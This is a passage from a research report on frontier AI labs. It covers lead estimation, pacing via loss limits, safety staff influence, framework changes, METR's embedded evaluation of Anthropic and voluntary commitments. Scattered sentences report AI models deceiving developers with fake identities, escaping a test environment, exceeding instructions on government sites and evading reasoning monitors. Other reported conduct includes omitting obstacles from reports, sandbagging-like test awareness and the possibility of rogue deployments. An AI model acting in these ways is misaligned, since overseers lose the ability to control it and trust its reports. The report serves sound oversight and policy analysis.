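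But loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's best evidence for this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, and scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. It might also encourage developers to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. (These scores can't be set beside Fable 5.2's 174. Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own private benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes on the index, warns against comparing the two directly.)

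Loss also can't yet show who is ahead. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki's, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) explains one problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with an average loss of 2 per word. If one averages two tokens per word and the other two and a half, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks better even though it predicts no better.

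Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for testing every developer's models. They worry more about cheating. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would need to inspect the training data and algorithms.

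Larsen and colleagues also point out that a company could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal these algorithms, or the company could use them to catch up quickly if the limit ended. This is bad for a limit that is supposed to last, but it means a single careful developer would lose less by pausing, because it would keep part of its lead as unused knowledge. Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a limit on loss would be better than none, especially if it also restricted work on algorithms.

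Kaplan would rather use an index of finished models' capabilities, together with tests of how well those models can avoid detection by safety monitors and an estimate of how far AI has sped up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. A safety organisation estimating a lead needs much the same information. The auditors are probably the most important part, because without them every figure for an unreleased model comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

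### Spending a lead on safety

One plan is for a careful developer to move as fast as it can until its models are just short of the dangerous level, then stop and use its lead for safety research. Models are most informative at that point.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes this plan to Anthropic based on the company's behaviour. In this account, Anthropic would then finish the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic doesn't describe its strategy this way, and Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

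CA23 calls the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic looks likely to have a lead of less than a month to use. The tie in November supports that estimate. A company expecting four months could plan a serious research programme, but a week would allow little more than repeating its tests.

Anthropic's recent commitments are also small. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, this delays the escape by at most 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, and would like a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait may reflect how little of its lead it thinks it can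 give up alone. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice if OpenAI really is only a week behind.

The plan also requires the developer to know when it is just short of the dangerous level, because stopping too early wastes the lead and stopping too late makes it useless. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

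CA23 supports the plan by arguing that few other plans for getting through this period are worked out in full, that commercial success brings political influence, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, argues that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, which is also a practical reason for staying near the front.

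A better defence of the plan is that AI can also speed up the safety research done during a short lead. Suppose AI makes all research ten times as fast. A ten-week lead shrinks to one week, but the developer can do ten weeks' worth of safety research in that week. So faster progress doesn't by itself ruin the plan, provided that AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else. That's a demanding condition, because people need time to check the results and decide whether to trust them.

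The best defence of the plan is that the nearest rival may not be the dangerous one. If OpenAI and the other American developers near the frontier slowed down too, the time available would be Anthropic's lead over the nearest developer that refused. That might be a Chinese company several months behind, which would leave enough time for useful work. But the plan would then depend on an agreement or a law that binds the other American developers, and Anthropic can't produce either by being slightly ahead.

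### Signs that someone has misjudged a lead

A funder or director who hears that a developer is ahead by some number of months should be suspicious in these cases:

- The estimate compares release dates or public scores only. It could be wrong in either direction, since both the leader and the rival may have better models that they haven't released.
- It converts points into months at last year's pace, or at the leader's pace instead of the rival's.
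- It treats a gap in computing power as a gap in capability of the same size.
- It compares two companies' losses without testing their models on the same text and correcting for tokens.
- It assumes that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's methods.
- The company describes its lead as large to investors and customers but as dangerously small when someone proposes a slowdown.
- The "rival" changes during the argument, so that a pause is impossible because of a competitor one week behind, and the competitor is reckless because it is Chinese.
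- Nobody outside the company has seen the unreleased models on which the claim depends.

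## What safety staff can change inside a developer

An estimate of a developer's lead depends mostly on facts that only its staff know, such as how good its unreleased models are and when the next training run will start. Some of those staff can also act on what they know. This is the basic case for getting people who worry about catastrophic risk hired at frontier developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have employed such people from the beginning, and the long record of what they have changed is mixed.

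### What insiders can do

Research is the least controversial work that safety staff can do inside a developer. Outside researchers usually get a model at about the same time as customers do, whereas staff can study it during training and repeat an experiment on the next version. Staff can also get the developer to use their results. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team before resigning. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, Sharma's farewell letter listed work on why models flatter their users, and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into production. An outside group could have designed those defences but not deployed them.

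Staff may also have a say in whether the company trains or releases a model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it internally. Whoever designs that test and sets its pass mark has real power before the model is released, which matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The people who write the safety framework have similar power.

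Insiders can influence what a company asks governments for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules for all AI companies. Junior staff have to act together to be heard. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter backing Anthropic against pressure from the US Department of War. They wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies, which could only work if nobody knew where the others stood (quoted in Reece, 2026).

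Finally, safety staff can warn people outside the company. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving models, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported.

Much of this work also benefits the company, since a model that doesn't help terrorists is easier to sell and published research attracts recruits. The influence of safety staff is therefore best judged by cases in which safety would have required the company to give up money, computing power or its position against competitors.

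### The race to the top

Amodei describes three ways one careful company could make the whole industry safer. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. They may copy its good practices to compete for staff. And the public can oversee the industry better if companies publish detailed analyses of the risks.

Competition for staff is the most concrete of these, and it is why Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic. Rivals can see that they are losing recruits for lack of a practice, so nobody has to convince them that it is right. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

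A safety organisation could use this mechanism without placing anyone at a developer. It could ask every candidate it advises to give their reasons to each company they turn down, even if they turn down all of them.

Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, although he thinks a leading company also does more to raise other companies' standards. Suppose Anthropic's presence at the front brings dangerous AI forward by two months, and each lost month of preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Its example would then have to cut the risk from the whole industry by more than one percentage point to outweigh the added risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Amodei adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument for staying in the lead.

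The best evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced the other two. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting the idea from outside, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably had some influence, though we can't tell how much.

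Shaya Zarkesh thinks the race to the top has stopped working. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

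Zarkesh's explanation is that Anthropic justifies its speed largely by distrusting everyone else who might lead. Its staff would find their own work harder to defend if they thought better of OpenAI, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of it. He says he didn't realise how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he left. He believes that Anthropic has sped up the race, including in China, where developers can train on its models' outputs, and that its hawkish views have hampered cooperation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, he also argues that it's hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence.

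This is one former employee's judgement, and Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, work on regulation and some real sacrifices, such as moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. When OpenAI disclosed its pretraining losses, Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve, so distrust hasn't ended all cooperation. But the bias Zarkesh describes would be especially damaging to a decision about pausing, because the break-even rule depends on how dangerous the rival is, and staff with this motive would overestimate that danger.

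### OpenAI's superalignment team and its board

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to use over those four years.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team reportedly never got the share of compute that OpenAI had promised it, and OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

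The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of the original amount is under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI set no yearly minimum, and no outsider could check what the team received. In August 2026 the company did shift resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), but that was after one of its models had escaped a test environment.

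OpenAI's board had far more formal power than any research team. It governed a non-profit whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of compute, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

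It's debatable whether OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive over safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the dismissal hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case still shows the limits of a veto, since the board had the legal right to make its decision but couldn't enforce it when the staff, the investors and the compute could all go elsewhere. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that the dismissal had put at risk. Staff could in principle threaten to resign en masse to demand more caution, but at OpenAI they used that threat to bring back the chief executive.

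### How companies have changed their safety frameworks

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0, from 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, a change Zarkesh blames on competitive pressure. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This is a much weaker promise, because the old policy required a pause if even one required safeguard was missing, while now the company's leaders would have to give up on its basic purpose.

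Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, mentions two complaints about earlier changes at Anthropic. One is that it trained models at one danger level before defining the warning signs for the next, despite having said it would define them first. The other is that it narrowed its rules against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that they no longer covered employees who already had access. Carlsmith thinks these choices may well have been reasonable, but takes them as evidence of how little one can rely on voluntary policies.

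OpenAI copied Anthropic's idea of a framework but added a clause that lets it loosen its own requirements. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and announce the adjustment publicly.

Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision covered models that might resist being modified or shut down, and OpenAI's blocking evaluation now applies before internal use. The companies seem willing to add tests and new categories of risk, but they have weakened the promises that would hurt them most if their rivals didn't follow, as we would expect if they fear being overtaken. An insider who writes a framework can probably add tests and risks to it more easily than keep a promise that puts the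 company at a disadvantage.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it was holding the model back because its researchers had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do while pursuing a task.

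This is the clearest recent case of safety staff stopping something valuable. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Pressure from outside the company also helped the researchers. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the second such pause in three months. Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down. Without this outside pressure, the same test results might not have stopped the release.

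OpenAI intended to keep the underlying base model and fix the problems in later versions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

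GPT-6 Astra is also a low standard for comparison. Jackson cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive developers. The comparison also doesn't show how far OpenAI fixed GPT-6.1's problems. The staff's veto was real, but it seems to have kept the next release about as safe as the last one, rather than safe in absolute terms.

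Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that a private company shouldn't be making it. OpenAI may not always be so careful, and nothing obliges its rivals to hold back a similar model.

### Whether to take the job

80,000 Hours has advised people on whether to work at frontier labs since 2023. Its 2024 review drew on three surveys of people it considered experts: one about taking roles that advance AI capabilities, and two follow-ups. It concluded that "it's complicated" and that the considerations are highly debated. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, so the surveys are better evidence that knowledgeable people disagree than of how many hold each view.

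80,000 Hours' advice on working at a frontier lab depends mostly on the job. It thinks that roles in alignment research, security and safety policy can be among the best available. It recommends avoiding the great majority of other jobs, including sales, communications and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It also warns against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture.

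Carlsmith argues for joining a developer and is unusually frank about the dangers. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and left to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and he says a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try to build it.

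He joined anyway because he thinks some useful actions are much easier from inside. A developer can study frontier models and share the results, show credible evidence of danger and support the right regulation. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, but doesn't think the decision depends on it, because one person's work can be good even if the institution's isn't. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but wants some people to use the extra time to work on making AI safe. He admits that his case has a weakness, because he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

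Joe Rogero, who thinks people give up on a global halt too easily, always advises against working at a frontier lab. He thinks the labs' main product is research that speeds up dangerous AI, and that most of their safety work either helps them continue that research or gives them an excuse to. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behaviour. Researchers developed it partly for alignment, and it made chatbots much easier to sell.

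The best reply is that a technique can speed up AI and still reduce risk. Companies would probably have found another way to make chatbots useful, and knowing how to shape a model's behaviour is valuable whoever builds it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it says people disagree strongly about which research does. Rogero's argument therefore works better as a test for particular projects than as a rule against all of them. A safety team should be able to say how its work would differ if the company had no products to sell.

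Rogero also doubts that anyone joining now could slow a company down. A new recruit would have to reach a position of influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook and then push against its financial interests. The Astra case is the obvious counterexample, but it doesn't show that someone joining now would have that influence. Another problem, according to Carlsmith, is that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He joined anyway because he thought the constitution work suited him especially well.

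80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the reply some people give, that somebody else would take the job anyway, because the company presumably expects its chosen candidate to do the work better than the next one. The argument also applies equally to harmful and good work. If someone else would have done the same safety research, the person who takes the job adds little.

The value of taking a lab job also depends on what the next candidate would do if rejected. Suppose your safety research at the lab would be worth 10 units, the next candidate's would be worth 7, and you could do 4 units of work outside. If the next candidate would give up on AI safety, taking the job adds 3 units but loses the 4 you would have done outside. If they would do 2 units of work for an outside organisation, taking the job adds 5 and loses 4, so it is worth taking. These numbers are invented, but an organisation that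 places people often knows the other candidates and can make a reasonable guess at the real values.

### Money, contracts and colleagues

Frontier developers usually pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who judges whether a model is safe may lose a lot of money by saying it isn't. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable with this. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, but he recognises that some risk remains.

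Another Anthropic employee replied to the same reader that shares had never noticeably affected their arguments inside the company, and that they had pledged half of theirs to charity. Someone else objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee conceded that donating the shares doesn't remove the problem, because the donor still wants the charities to receive more. This should worry safety organisations that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, since they would also have an interest in the company's success.

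Developers can use contracts to silence staff after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry and let former staff keep their shares. Anthropic also used secret agreements of this kind and has since stopped enforcing them.

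Candidates can negotiate what they may publish, as Carlsmith did before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if he couldn't write as he wishes, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

No contract can prevent colleagues from gradually influencing safety staff. Zarkesh says that biases are hard to recognise when everyone around you is intelligent, well-intentioned and shares them. 80,000 Hours recommends that staff keep friends and intellectual contacts outside the company, and enough savings to quit.

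Warning the authorities is safer than it used to be. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has prohibited retaliation against some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person in the company. It protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover talking to journalists.

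Rogero has three doubts about relying on whistleblowers. Junior staff may never see the crucial evidence. Anyone who speaks out will probably lose access, so they get only one chance. And there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. These are good reasons not to take a job mainly to sound the alarm. They also suggest giving insiders a way to report smaller concerns earlier, which embedded evaluators might provide.

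### Checks before and after placing someone

An organisation that helps people into these jobs needs evidence that the placements work, and the employees themselves aren't neutral judges of that. It could ask for the following:

| Question | Before the person starts | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| What can they veto? | Which rule lets their team block training, internal use or release, and who can overrule it? | What did the team block, for how long, and what did the company release instead? |
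| What may they publish? | What needs approval, and what restrictions continue after they leave? | Has the company delayed, altered or stopped anything they wanted to publish? |
| What resources will they have? | How much compute is promised, as a share of which total, and by what date? | How much did they receive? |
| Which decision do they hope to change? | What would the company probably do without them? | Did it do something else, and does anyone outside their team agree that they were the reason? |
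| Can they afford to leave? | How much of their wealth depends on the company's share price? | Has their job drifted towards making models more capable? |

The most important question is whether safety staff have changed a company decision, and confidentiality makes it the hardest to answer. Employees may be unable to describe the decision at all, but they can usually say whether there was one and roughly what the company gave up. A delayed release or a reallocation of compute is much stronger evidence of influence than an invitation to more meetings.

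It's best to agree in advance what would count as failure. For instance, an organisation might decide to stop recommending a team that hasn't changed any costly decisions in 18 months. Safety research is an exception because it can be valuable without changing the company's decisions, as long as the researchers can publish it.

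## Evaluation contracts and voluntary commitments

Safety staff inside a developer see much more than outside critics do but can publish much less. Some safety organisations take a middle course by staying independent and negotiating access to a developer's models, records or staff, usually accepting limits on what they can publish. Developers also make public promises, which give outsiders something to check even without an access agreement.

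### What evaluators get, and who controls it

In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator gets a model shortly before release, tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and reports the results. METR, the best-known evaluator of this kind, says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

A pre-release test can miss dangers that arise earlier. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to its *Updates* list. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, and evaluating the version meant for customers couldn't have ruled out that attack.

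An embedded evaluator is supposed to close this gap by following development as it happens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

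Amodei's precedent for this is banking. Examiners from federal regulators work full-time at the largest American banks, but on very different terms:

| | Pre-release evaluation | METR at Anthropic | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Mainly one model, for a limited time | Internal tools and staff | Any record they ask for |
| Who pays? | The developer or the evaluator's donors | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | A public agency, often from compulsory fees on banks |
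| Who may publish? | It depends on the contract | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | The agency, which keeps most findings secret |
| Who can end the access? | The developer | Anthropic, since no law requires it | Not the bank |
| What happens if they find a serious problem? | They can warn the developer | They can warn Anthropic and the public | The agency can fine the bank, order changes or remove managers |

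METR is better placed than a bank examiner to inform the public, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. According to InternetUA's report on the agreement (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

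Gyges (2026) considers the comparison with banking dishonest in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent, since a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. A lesser objection is that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. The publication rights that Anthropic granted a month later resolve neither objection.

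METR has described its role more modestly than some of its supporters have. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

METR takes no cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues could be worth millions of dollars. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and an evaluator that needs free model access for its research comes close to that. METR could probably manage without it, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller evaluator might find it much harder to risk offending a developer that provides free access.

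*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors. It describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Banks also pay for much of their supervision, but they can't choose their examiners or stop paying them.

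Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. If METR found similar problems at Anthropic, it would have no formal power to make the company fix them.

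### What METR has found

Evaluators can find defects with very little labour. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI later in the year, with similar results. Developers have good reason to welcome this work because it shows them what to fix.

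METR has also challenged developers' arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research as very low. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this rating. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

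The most important test of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

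METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, METR's main measurement, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

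Access to internal models made a difference to this result. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's second November report compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In its public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup of its research from AI, but one that was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that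 one private indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Rounding matters here because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones, so we can't tell whether METR's review changed its mind. But METR could not have made its criticism from the public report alone.

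### What access doesn't solve

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing a better training method would shorten the time available to everyone. But a company would also want to hide such information from competitors for commercial reasons, and readers can't separate the two motives. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed the redactions in another Anthropic report and judged them justified on balance.

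The agreement at least let METR disclose that material had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on that material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz would like less redaction and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A less confrontational option would be to let a government body read the full version in confidence.

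The November assessment only partly tested the embedded arrangement. METR began work in August, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to the preset categories. Later reports may therefore be more open, although a category as broad as model architecture could still let Anthropic redact a lot.

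Staffing is also a problem. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about half a year of one person's work. At a company with 1,000 employees, a team that size has one evaluator for every 400 employees, and Anthropic has several thousand. Such a small team can answer one well-chosen question but can't check everything the company does.

An evaluator that needs companies to invite it back may also criticise them too gently. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms of the assessment unusually frankly. The companies couldn't veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn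 silently before agreeing what METR could disclose, so the public couldn't have known if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR also objected only to the more serious redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a serious danger. But one reader of the report commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation. This will be true of most evaluators until a law requires developers to be evaluated.

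Evaluations are also limited by the state of the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there are clear standards to audit against. Financial auditors can compare accounts with agreed rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests without being any safer. Cotra works at METR, which is itself an evaluator, so this criticism comes from inside the field. Without agreed standards, an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement, which makes hidden evidence a bigger problem than it would be in accounting.

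A safety organisation negotiating access can get better terms than METR had in its early 2026 pilot. It could ask the developer to agree in advance that either side will announce publicly if the work ends early, and that the evaluator will say when a redaction could mislead readers. It could also ask that a government body receive a complete copy of the report. A developer that refuses all three terms probably wants an endorsement more than an evaluation.

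### Whether developers kept their earlier promises

Voluntary commitments cover more companies than evaluation contracts. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House, including having their models tested before release, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models and helping people identify AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024.

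*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights and may do so without describing how, so 17% probably understates their actual security. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments also publish verifiable evidence of how they meet them.

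The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define intolerable levels of risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels.

METR's list of published frameworks from 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, named eight companies, half of the original signatories. That was still up from three at the time of the Seoul summit, so the promise probably achieved something. It had a deadline, and anyone could see whether a company had published a document.

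*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The criteria were much stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, but it does show that a company could do little and still claim to have kept it.

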